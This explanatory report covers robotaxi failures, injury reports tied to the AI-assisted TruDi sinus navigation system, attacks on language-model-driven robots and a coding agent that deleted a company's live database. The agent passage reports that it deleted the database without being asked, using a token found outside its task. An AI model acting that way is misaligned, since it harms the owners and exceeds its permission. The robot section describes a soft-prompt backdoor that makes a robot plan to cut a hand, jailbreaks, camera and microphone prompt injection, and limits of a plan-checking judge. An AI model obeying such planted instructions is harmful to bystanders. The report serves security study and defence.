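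Waymo's improvement in injury crashes is smallest for rear-end crashes. Its cars had 88, compared with an expected 169. The figures do not separate crashes in which the Waymo was hit from those in which it hit another vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in Phoenix in which a Waymo braked and changed lanes because of a dog, and another vehicle hit it from behind.

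Crash rates leave out most of the harm that a stopped fleet can do. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, as police records do for human drivers. If a robotaxi blocks a lane and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash does not count against Waymo. The data also omit delays to emergency vehicles, such as an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late.

The large number of miles is also weaker evidence about emergencies than about ordinary driving, because a few hundred million miles contain many thousands of chances to hit a pedestrian but only a handful of city-wide blackouts and no major earthquake. Koopman called the December blackout a preview of what will happen in an earthquake. Neither the crash record nor Baidu's safety claims can show whether he is right. In November Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said that Apollo Go's record was about ten times better than that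 of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026), but a stoppage with no reported injuries would hardly change that figure.

California already requires companies to report two-minute stops every quarter, and these stops are a more suitable measure. But Waymo treats its regular figures as confidential and says it released those for December 20 as an exception.

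### How regulators responded

A few weeks after the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new permits for self-driving vehicles nationwide, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. The authorities had resumed issuing permits by late July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

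China is also preparing a mandatory national standard. According to 凤凰网, the draft completed on June 16 requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. This rule would address the suspected cause in Wuhan and would also have applied to the waiting cars in San Francisco.

The United States had no federal law on the safety of self-driving vehicles when Gioino wrote in May, and a bill that would create one was still a draft. On July 8, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, and said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" (NHTSA, 2026). The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as the obvious target.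 Besides the San Francisco cases, a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, on March 1.

The letter's only commitment for the end of July was to schedule meetings by then, although The Next Web describes that date as NHTSA's deadline for a solution. NHTSA says in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has begun work on performance standards for self-driving vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. It is also removing older requirements that driverless vehicles cannot easily meet.

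California has gone further on emergencies. San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis because the state controls their permits. Since July 1, 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has required companies to let emergency crews reach a human operator by telephone within 30 seconds. Crews can also tell companies to keep their cars out of an emergency area, and police can issue citations when a driverless car breaks traffic rules. The telephone rule would help most if companies kept separate staff for that line, since a blackout could otherwise overload it again.

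Regulators have since acted on faults that Waymo had tried to fix. On November 6, NHTSA began investigating whether an earlier update had stopped 2,895 Waymo cars from passing school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the update everywhere, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. On November 17, the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order followed new encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, three months after Waymo resumed freeway service. It does not cover the city streets where the cars stopped in December and July.

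## AI-assisted sinus surgery and the injury reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then a Johnson & Johnson company, added machine learning to it in 2021. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 in the four years after it. Two patients who suffered strokes allege in lawsuits that the AI contributed, but nobody has established that it did.

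Unlike a robotaxi, TruDi does not move anything. It can harm a patient only through what the surgeon does after looking at the screen.

### What the surgeon sees

The sinuses are air-filled spaces in the bones around the nose. Surgeons usually reach them through the nostrils with a thin camera, which cannot show what lies behind the bone. A navigation system shows those hidden areas using a CT scan taken before the operation.

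The FDA's 2020 clearance documents for TruDi, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, describe a system that shows the tip of a surgical instrument as an icon on the patient's scan. A pad generates a weak magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the tip. The software calculates the tip's position from that current ten times a second. The surgeon lines up the scan with the patient's head by registering points on the patient's anatomy with a probe, and a tracker on the forehead corrects for later movement.

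The 2021 software added two features, TruSeg and TruPath. According to Acclarent (2022), TruSeg automatically labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan and alerts the surgeon when an instrument approaches one. TruPath calculates the shortest route that reaches a target without crossing bone. Charles Ebert, a surgeon and Acclarent consultant, told Kean (2022) that surgeons can also mark structures, such as a small artery, as "anti-targets" that trigger a warning.

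None of these descriptions suggests that a trained model calculates the tip's position. Two different errors could therefore lead to the same injury. A bad sensor, calibration or alignment could put the icon in the wrong place, even in a system without AI. Or the model could label the artery in the wrong place while the icon is correct.

### How a few millimetres can cause a stroke

The carotid arteries, which supply the brain, run beside the deepest sinuses, in places separated from them by less than a millimetre of bone. The roof of the sinuses is part of the base of the skull. An instrument that breaks through it can injure the brain or release the cerebrospinal fluid that surrounds the brain.

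TruDi's accuracy specification is 2 mm RMS (root mean square), the square root of the average squared error. If errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, a system that only just meets the specification will be off by more than 3 mm about 8 per cent of the time. TruDi's error in simulated operations was lower than the specification, at 1.1 mm.

A proximity warning offers little protection when the icon for the instrument tip is in the wrong place. Suppose the software is set to warn the surgeon when the tip is 5 mm from the carotid artery, but bad alignment makes the tip appear 3 mm farther away than it is. The warning then sounds only when the tip is 2 mm away. This is a common-mode failure, because the display and the warning use the same wrong position. An artery label drawn 3 mm too far from the tip would delay the warning just as much.

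### Relying on the display

Surgeons can check the icon's position by touching a landmark they recognise. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) analysed FDA reports on navigation systems from 2018 to 2022 and found that surgeons were more likely to abandon navigation when the system was imprecise than when it had another fault. They evidently noticed many of the errors.

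A missing warning is harder to notice, because the screen looks normal. In an invented example, a surgeon working alone notices 95 of every 100 dangerous approaches and misses 5. A warning system that independently catches 80 per cent of dangerous approaches would leave only 1 missed. But if the surgeon comes to rely on the system and notices only 70 without help, it catches 24 of the other 30 and 6 go unnoticed, which is slightly worse for patients than having no warning system.

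No published evidence shows that TruDi had this effect, but the example shows why an accuracy test of the software alone cannot establish whether it makes surgery safer.

### The reports before and after 2021

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, brought the TruDi reports to wide attention. Before AI features were added to TruDi, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

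The reports are unconfirmed. The FDA says such reports often lack detail, may describe the same incident more than once and cannot establish blame by themselves. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the alleged injuries and TruDi or its AI.

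That fairly describes the public evidence, but Integra has an interest in the answer, and a report that doesn't establish a cause doesn't rule one out.

### Why tenfold reports need not mean a worse device

The increase was roughly ninefold per year, from fewer than three reports to about 25. To interpret it, one would need the number of operations, which is missing. The number of reports is

*R* = *N* × *p* × *q*,

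where *N* is the number of operations, *p* is the chance of a fault in each, and *q* is the share of faults that someone reports. A tenfold rise in *R* can come from any of the three, or from a combination. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Operations | Faults per 1,000 operations | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10,000 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| After: worse device | 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 100 |
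| After: wider use | 100,000 | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| After: wider use, more reporting | 40,000 | 10 | 25% | 100 |
| After: safer device, much wider use, more reporting | 100,000 | 5 | 20% | 100 |

Wider use could plausibly explain the rise in reports, since new products often spread quickly in their first years, but Reuters gives no sales or usage figures. Publicity can also raise the share of problems that get reported. The Reuters article cannot have had this effect, because its count ends before publication, but lawsuits and recalls may have. A 2023 recall notice included a request for hospitals to report any problems.

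Of the eight reports from before the change, one described an injury, compared with about one in ten afterwards. This share does not depend directly on the number of operations, and it shows no sign that the faults became more harmful. However, eight reports are very few, and the share would stay the same if the device failed more often in the same ways.

For other navigation systems, the 2022 analysis found 1,857 adverse events in 1,565 reports. Only 23 of the events, about 1 per cent, were harm to a patient. TruDi's higher share could mean that its faults are more dangerous, or that fewer of its minor faults are reported to the FDA. In the same analysis, the odds of a fluid leak were 16.5 times as high with imprecision as with other device faults (95 per cent confidence interval 3.66 to 74). The estimate is very uncertain, but it supports the idea that a wrong icon can lead to injury, with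 or without AI.

### Recalls with other explanations

Two recalls show how TruDi could display a wrong position for reasons with no obvious connection to machine learning. On November 12, 2021, weeks after the AI launch, Acclarent recalled 1,543 suction instruments that it had calibrated incorrectly. According to RegDataLab (2021), which republishes FDA data, the notice warned of damage to the carotid artery or optic nerve if the surgeon missed the error. In a simple before-and-after comparison, any reports about these instruments would count against the AI.

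FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes the second recall, in which software version 2.3.1 showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The FDA listed the cause as "Software Design Change", and Acclarent told hospitals to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2. The record does not mention AI, but it shows that a change to TruDi's software could produce the kind of error alleged in most of the injury reports. The suspicion about the 2021 update is therefore reasonable, although the evidence for it is weak.

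### What evidence would decide the question

The most useful data would be the number of operations performed with each software version and whether the surgeon had switched on the AI features. Researchers could then compare similar operations at the same hospitals. Severe injuries are so rare that the study would have to be large. If an injury normally occurred in 1 operation in 2,000 and the AI doubled the risk, researchers would need about 47,000 operations in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Position errors are presumably more common than injuries, so a study that measured them directly could be smaller.

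To explain a single injury, investigators would want the original scan, the labels the model drew on it, the recorded path of the icon and a scan taken afterwards. If the model misplaced the artery's label but the icon was accurate, the AI would be a likely contributor. If the label was right but the icon was wrong, the fault was probably in the tracking or alignment.

Some of this evidence may not exist, because version 2 did not support archiving patient data, according to the 2023 clearance documents, also republished by Innolitics. Version 3 added archiving, but the FDA cleared it in July 2023, after both operations in the lawsuits.

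### The two lawsuits

Erin Ralph had her operation in Fort Worth, Texas, on June 23, 2022, according to the AI Incident Database, a public register that lists the AI's role as alleged. The surgeon, Marc Dean, was inflating a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him, that a carotid artery was injured, and that the resulting clot caused her stroke. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Her lawyer told a judge that Dean's records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. A court order keeps the records private, and Reuters could not check them.

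Donna Fernihough had the same type of operation with the same surgeon on May 19, 2023, the date given in AI Incident Database's *AI-Enabled TruDi Navigation System Was Alleged to Have Contributed to Patient's Stroke*. She alleges that her carotid artery "blew" and that she had a stroke that day. Her suit also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI as a marketing tool, that Dean warned of unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning.

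The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. If it means that the model labels 80 per cent of a structure, the unlabelled part could be harmless on the far side of an eye but dangerous on the side of an artery nearest the instrument.

Dean had consulted for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation. Both cases involved the same surgeon and the same device, so it is impossible to tell from them alone whether the device or something else the operations had in common contributed to the injuries. Nothing made public shows that Dean made an error.

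Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi. The 2020 clearance documents name Biosense Webster (Israel) as the physical manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor, but the FDA's 2023 recall record lists Acclarent under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer".

Ralph had tried to obtain evidence before she sued. A trial court allowed her to question Acclarent and request documents, but the appeal court directed it to withdraw that order in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024). Yeary (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend device makers, reports that Ralph had already questioned her surgeon and the company that monitored her nerves during the operation, with "inconclusive" results about the cause. Acclarent had offered a sworn statement naming the AI supplier and saying whether the FDA had approved the AI component, but Ralph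 wanted the information from a witness her lawyers could question. The appeal court ruled only on her right to evidence at that stage, not on whether the AI was defective.

Both suits were still under way in February 2026. That month, *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that a federal judge in Fort Worth had urged the parties in an AI surgery case to resolve a dispute over evidence themselves. The court and the claims match Fernihough's suit. There appears to have been no public ruling since then on whether the AI caused either injury.

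### Reports and recalls across AI medical devices

Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on an FDA list of 1,357 products that use AI. At least 115 of the reports, or about 8 per cent, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

The true number of AI errors could be lower than 115, because a reported software problem may be an ordinary bug, such as a frozen screen. It could also be higher, because a nurse who reports a wrong reading may not know that a model produced it. Reporting varies greatly by type of device. Sinus navigation systems alone accounted for more reports in the 2018–2022 analysis than Reuters found for the whole AI list over nearly five years.

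At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one, attributing some of the others to how the data was displayed. If that is right, there were 16 times as many reports as actual misses, but Medtronic was reviewing its own device and declined to explain every case fully.

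A June 2025 report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, labelled fetal structures as the wrong body parts. The alleged error is closer to the one feared with TruDi. The report did not mention harm to anyone, and the software's owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

Recalls are somewhat better evidence than individual reports, because a company has to identify a problem before issuing one. In an August 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised by Reuters, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that testing before sale misses faults that appear quickly in use. The trained models were not necessarily at fault,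 since a recall of an AI device may concern a cable or, as with TruDi's suction instruments, a calibration.

### How the FDA cleared TruDi

Most AI devices reach the US market without tests on patients. Under the 510(k) procedure, the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which may contain no AI. The FDA cleared version 2 of TruDi in January 2020 based on a comparison with Acclarent's earlier navigation system and a competitor's. In simulated use, version 2 had an error of 1.1 mm, compared with 0.63 mm for Acclarent's earlier system and 1.79 mm for the competitor's. Version 3 was then compared with version 2, and the FDA cleared it 28 days after receiving the application.

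The tests for version 3 compared TruDi's positions with those of a highly accurate robot, and checked the software's functions, electrical safety and accuracy in a simulated procedure. Testing without patients is sensible for magnetic tracking, which a robot can check thoroughly, but comparing positions does not show whether a model labels the carotid artery correctly in people with unusual anatomy. The public summary lists manual editing of the labels among the new features and does not mention machine learning.

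It is unclear whether the FDA reviewed the AI features before their launch in 2021. The 2023 recall record links software version 2.3.1 to the January 2020 clearance, which came before the AI features launched. US rules let a manufacturer change a cleared device without a new application if the change could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer makes the initial judgement. Acclarent may have relied on this rule or obtained a separate clearance.

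Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that the FDA's traditional approach is "not up to the task" for AI. Current and former staff said that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workloads nearly doubled. A government spokesperson said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product.

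### Security and deliberate tampering

Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit security evidence with new applications. They must provide a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after the device is sold, show that they have processes to keep it secure, and list its software components. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 also covers threats specific to AI, including poisoning and evasion attacks. The section 524B requirements do not apply to devices cleared earlier unless the maker files a new application.

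There appears to be no confirmed case of someone harming a patient by tampering with medical AI. But TruDi can load scans over a hospital network or from a USB stick, and an attacker who altered a scan before it was loaded could make the display misleading even while the magnetic tracking worked perfectly. Incident reports would be a poor way to detect such an attack, because the surgeon would see only an icon that did not match the anatomy and would probably report imprecision.

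A keyed code like the one Alice and Bob used would let the system reject an altered scan, but it would not detect when the model mislabels a genuine one.

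## Robots that take instructions from language models

Some robots use a language model to decide what to do. The owner asks for something in ordinary words, the model writes a list of steps, and other software moves the robot. An attacker can plant a backdoor while the model is in training, or use prompt injection through the robot's microphone or camera. Researchers have done both with real robots.

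All of these attacks were demonstrations, and there appears to be no confirmed injury from a real attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because few such robots work among the public so far, and an investigator could easily mistake an injury caused by a hidden instruction for the result of an ordinary malfunction.

### From a request to a movement

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to serve an apple. The language model writes a plan from the actions the robot can perform: find the apple, pick it up, put it on the cutting board, find the knife, grab it, cut the apple. Ordinary software then carries out each step. It locates the apple in the camera image, calculates a path for the arm and drives the motors to follow it. The language model determines what the robot does, but usually not how fast or how hard it moves.

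Some newer robots replace the written plan with a *vision-language-action model*, which turns the request and the camera images directly into movements. These robots produce no list of steps for anyone to inspect.

An attacker can introduce a hostile instruction through the model's training, speech to the robot or the scene it observes. Corrupting the training requires access to the developer's data or tools, but the attacker can do this months ahead and from another country. Speaking to the robot requires a person or a loudspeaker within earshot. To place text or an object in the scene, the attacker needs only a moment in the room and can leave before the robot sees it.

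### A backdoor in a small add-on

Robot makers often use a general language model that runs on someone else's server. They can adapt it to kitchens or warehouses with *soft-prompt tuning*, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The tuning produces a soft prompt, a small block of numbers that goes to the model ahead of every request. The model processes it like a few dozen extra words. For Llama 2, a model with nearly 7 billion weights, a soft prompt 64 "words" long contains only about 260,000 numbers.

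In *MuTRAP* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University in New York State hid a backdoor in this block. A leading robotics conference accepted the paper for 2026. They assume that the attacker supplies the training examples or carries out the tuning, and never touches the robot or the central model.

An altered model could therefore reach robots through the supply chain. A robot maker that buys a ready-made kitchen add-on from a contractor could unknowingly install the backdoor, and inspecting the central model would not reveal it. If the maker uses the same add-on in all its kitchen robots, they would all have the backdoor.

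Let *F* be the language model, *P* the soft prompt, *x* a request and *t* a trigger word. The tuning looks for the *P* that makes this sum as small as possible:

error[*F*(*P*, *x*), normal plan] + error[*F*(*P*, *x*, *t*), attacker's plan]

The first term keeps the robot useful when the trigger is absent, and the second trains the model to write the attacker's plan whenever the trigger appears.

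The researchers tuned seven open models on 5,000 examples of household tasks, with two trigger words for each model. The attacker's plan was to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. Depending on the model and the trigger, the attack scored between 97.3 and 100 per cent. Without a trigger, the models scored at least 99.4 per cent for keeping harmful steps out of their plans.

The attack score gives partial credit, so a plan in which the robot fetched the knife but cut nothing would count as two-thirds of a success. This hardly changes the result, because even at a score of 97.3 per cent, at least 92 per cent of the plans must have contained all three steps.

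An attacker may want many triggers, so that others still work after the victim discovers one. The researchers tested this on GPT-2 Large, the oldest of the seven models. They compared two sets of triggers. One set contained triggers from earlier papers plus random words, and the other came from a search for the words most likely to produce the attacker's plan.

| Triggers | How the researchers chose them | Success of the weakest trigger | Attacks set off by other words |
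|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Earlier papers and random words | 86.7% | 71.6% |
| 10 | Search | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 | Earlier papers and random words | 84.7% | 40.3% |
| 20 | Search | 98.1% | 1.6% |

With unrelated triggers, the model apparently learned to treat almost any word in the trigger's position as a signal, so people would soon notice the attack. The triggers found by the search have something in common, which helps the model tell them from ordinary words. Different triggers can also start different plans. In one test, one word led to the knife plan and another to a plan to put a cat on a stove and turn on the stove, each with a score of 99.1 per cent.

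### The toy hand

For the physical demonstration, the researchers used an industrial robot arm on a wheeled base, with a depth camera overhead. Toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand lay on the table. The researchers asked the robot to "serve apple herical", where "herical" is a meaningless trigger word. The robot put the apple on the board and picked up the knife as usual, but the last step of its plan was to cut the hand.

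The demonstration shows that a real robot can carry out such a plan, but not how reliably, because all the success rates come from written plans and the paper gives no count of physical runs.

The planners were also far from ready for a real kitchen. On six simple tasks in a household simulator, such as turning on a light, five of the models had average success rates of 37 to 69 per cent before the attack and 45 to 71 per cent after it. The backdoor evidently did not harm their ordinary performance, which was already poor. The models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, and the researchers could not test proprietary ones.

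Al Nahian and colleagues argue that using several triggers should defeat existing backdoor scanners, which look for a single strong link between a word and a harmful output. This is plausible, but they left testing defences to future work.

The attacker still has to get the trigger word into a request, which normally means speaking to the robot or altering the text on its way to the model. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of attacks on AI systems with bodies, describes a backdoor triggered instead by a physical object in the robot's workspace. It also describes backdoors that need no tuning, because the attacker corrupts the worked examples that developers include in the model's instructions.

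### Checking the plan with a second model

A simple rule could have stopped the attack on the toy hand, since a kitchen robot has no reason to cut anything but food. But writing enough such rules is difficult. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) notes that fixed rules require expert knowledge of each setting and seldom carry over to a new one. This paper, from largely the same group, proposes that a second, trusted language model judge the robot's plan.

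Some harmful plans contain no step that looks harmful on its own. In one of the paper's examples, a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later uses it to serve coffee. If the plan includes enough other chores between those steps, a judge reviewing it can easily lose track of the cup.

PROTEA therefore removes objects not involved in the plan from the description of the room, then checks the steps one at a time. For each step, the judge receives the proposed action, the earlier actions and the current state of the remaining objects. If the judge classifies the action as harmless, another call to the language model updates the state, for example by recording that the cup now contains bleach. If it classifies the action as harmful, the robot stops.

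The researchers tested the method by inserting harmful behaviour into 750 harmless household plans. They wrote 91 harmful behaviours in six categories: fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, poisoning and the loss of important items. None of the categories covers a robot that cuts or strikes a person, so the tests do not directly measure protection against the knife plan.

The table compares PROTEA with the simpler method of showing the judge the whole plan and the whole room at once. The false alarm figures are calculated from the paper's *precision*, the share of alarms that were correct.

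| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan at once | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | False alarms per 100 correct ones, whole plan at once | False alarms per 100 correct ones, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 11 | 24 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 4 | 33 |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 8 | 45 |

For these three models, PROTEA caught hardly any more harmful plans and raised many more false alarms. The judges flagged steps that looked suspicious in isolation, such as approaching a bin, and steps that were merely wasteful, such as throwing away clean towels.

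PROTEA did help three weaker judges. When given whole plans, Llama 3.3 caught 78.7 per cent of the harmful ones, Mixtral 53.2 per cent and Phi-4 50.7 per cent. They did worst when the harmful steps were far apart. Checking each plan step by step raised their detection rates substantially, even on the hardest plans. All six judges are older than the models now on sale, which may do better with either method.

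Altaweel and colleagues do not report how often each judge stopped a harmless plan, and this rate cannot be calculated from precision alone. If half of the test plans were harmful, GPT-4o-mini would have stopped about 10 per cent of the harmless ones when it judged whole plans, and about 22 per cent with PROTEA. At those rates, a household robot that does 20 harmless jobs a day would stop needlessly two to four times. Because harmful plans would be extremely rare in most homes, nearly every alarm would be false, and owners would be tempted to switch the check off.

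### Words and images as commands

Attackers can also manipulate a robot without altering its model. In a *jailbreak*, the person giving the instructions gets the model to ignore its safety rules, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story. Robots are harder to jailbreak in one respect, because the model's answer has to be a command the robot can execute. Ma and colleagues describe how the RoboPAIR method overcomes this difficulty. One model writes a jailbreak, a judge scores the robot's answer, and a third component checks that the robot could execute it. The cycle then repeats.

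According to the University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, RoboPAIR jailbroke three systems, including the Go2, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. The researchers had no access to the Go2's code and could only exchange text with it. The three manufacturers did not respond to requests for comment.

A group called BT6 returned to the Go2 at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes the demonstration. BT6 paired the robot dog with two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model. The attackers used only the robot's camera and microphone, without breaking into its controller, stealing a password or changing its built-in software.

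In one test, the microphone picked up phrases spoken nearby, the model treated them as part of its instructions, and the robot could then behave more aggressively. In another, the robot's behaviour changed markedly after its camera read a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump. Antipov's headline says the robot attacked a person, but the article mentions no injury and includes no success rates or response from Unitree.

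BT6 distinguishes between a robot that makes one wrong movement and one that stops obeying its operator. In the second case, the hostile text leads the robot to ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands. A shouted "stop" is then a poor fallback because it passes through the same model as the attack, but a switch that cuts power to the motors would still work.

The group also found risky functions in the Go2's software, including a skill whose name refers to attacking people and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. A model that follows a hostile instruction might be able to use them.

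An attacker may also want a robot to do nothing. Ma and colleagues describe altered images that make a vision-language-action model repeatedly output "stop". This would be a nuisance in a warehouse, but a robot that freezes while helping a patient out of bed could cause the patient to fall.

### Why a harmless plan can be a dangerous movement

A written plan leaves out most of what determines whether a movement is safe. "Bring the pan to the table" doesn't specify the speed, the force, the path or who is standing nearby. A robot could follow the same plan with its arm moving at 0.25 or 2 metres per second, but a collision at the higher speed would involve 64 times as much energy. If the moving part of the arm and its load weigh 10 kilograms together, the energy rises from 0.3 to 20 joules.

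Small errors also matter more when they affect a robot's movements. If a camera is misaligned by 2 degrees, the robot will misjudge the position of an object a metre away by about 3.5 centimetres. That may not matter when it is picking up a cushion, but if it is slicing an apple that someone is holding, the blade could reach their fingers even though the instruction to cut the apple was sound.

A plan can also become unsafe after a judge approves it. The kitchen may be empty during the check, and a child may put a hand on the cutting board ten seconds later. Ma and colleagues conclude that checking a plan once before the robot starts cannot guarantee safety, because the same action has different consequences in different physical states.

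PROTEA addresses part of this problem. Its record of the room can show that a cup contains bleach, but it checks steps written as text, so it would not catch an arm that swings too fast. The survey describes other research that uses international safety standards to grade robot errors by speed, collision and distance from people. Those measurements are more directly related to injury than a check of a plan's wording.

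Improving the language model's reasoning would help less than one might expect. Ma and colleagues cite the BadRobot experiments, in which a model could refuse a harmful request in words and still output the commands to carry it out. Testing only the spoken answers would have missed this failure.

### The model, the robot's software or the join between them

Ma and colleagues argue that many failures come from a mismatch between the language model and the robot's conventional machinery, which neither language-model security nor robot security explains alone. The arguments about speed and changing surroundings support this view. But their survey collects attacks from research papers, where new kinds of attack are overrepresented, so it cannot show which weakness an attacker would use in practice.

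Recent work on commercial robots suggests that ordinary software is the easiest way to attack them. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. The software relied on built-in encryption keys that had become public, so a stranger within range could run commands on the robot without involving a language model.

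Similar flaws have kept appearing. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (August 2026) reported two separate ways to gain full control of a Unitree humanoid, one starting over Bluetooth. It had not been verified which software versions fix the flaws. Modern Robotics' round-up *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (December 4, 2026) describes flaws in robot vacuum cleaners and a military-style robot dog, only some of which had been repaired. It rates the practical risk to most British households as small.

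Failure First's *We rebooted a robot by guessing 1234* describes a research team's attack on a toy robot car that used Anthropic's Claude as a companion for a seven-year-old. The model refused every prompt injection the team tried, including a driving command disguised as homework. The team then guessed the robot's PIN on the first attempt and rebooted it within a minute, without involving the model. This is one blog post about one robot, but it shows that a well-defended model gives little protection when attackers can bypass it.

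An attacker can also combine the two weaknesses. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's December 2025 congress, researchers used a single sentence to jailbreak the language model on a Unitree humanoid, and from there gained full control of the robot's software. A robot's software should prevent a sentence from leading to full control, however the model interprets it. The same risk exists wherever robot software gives a language model more access than its task requires.

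Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), an investor's analysis, describes a related demonstration in Shanghai in late 2025. A Unitree humanoid robot struck a mannequin on the head after a spoken command, and the attack spread to nearby robots. The security team had taken over the robot's operating system, so the language model may not have been at fault.

The table sets out where each attack got in and what might have prevented it.

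| Demonstration | Way in | Result | Possible prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binghamton robot arm | Tuning of the language model | A plan to cut a toy hand | Trusted tuning data, or a rule against cutting anything but food |
| Go2 at Black Hat | Microphone and camera | More aggressive behaviour | A model that ignores strangers' instructions, or limits on approaching people |
| Unitree Bluetooth setup | Ordinary software | Control of the robot | A software repair |
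| Humanoid at the hacker congress | A sentence, then the robot's software | Full control | A more resistant model, or less access for the model |
| Toy robot car | A guessed PIN | A reboot | A better PIN |

Ordinary software flaws currently give an attacker the most control for the least effort. Fixing them would not remove the danger, though, because bug-free software would still have carried out the Binghamton plan exactly as written. The survey is therefore right about the connection between the language model and the robot. In the first two cases, a limit on the robot's movements could have prevented harm even though the model's output was wrong, and the maker could set that limit without knowing the trigger word or the hostile phrase.

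## AI agents that deleted live data

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds while doing a job meant for a test system. PocketOS later recovered its data. In October, a Swedish newspaper reported that another agent had erased a finished season of a television show, but the broadcaster says a person did it. Nobody has reported an attacker in either case, but an agent that followed a hostile instruction could do the same damage with the same access.

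### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a programming tool in which a language model edits files and runs commands. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship.

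Anysphere made Cursor, according to *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026). *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) incorrectly describes Cursor as "operated by Anthropic". SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, almost four months after the deletion (Verdict, 2026).

The agent was doing a routine task in a *staging environment*, where developers test changes before customers use them. It ran into a mismatched login credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the cloud equivalent of a disk, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required a token, a string of characters that works like a password between programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane says his company had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also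 delete volumes.

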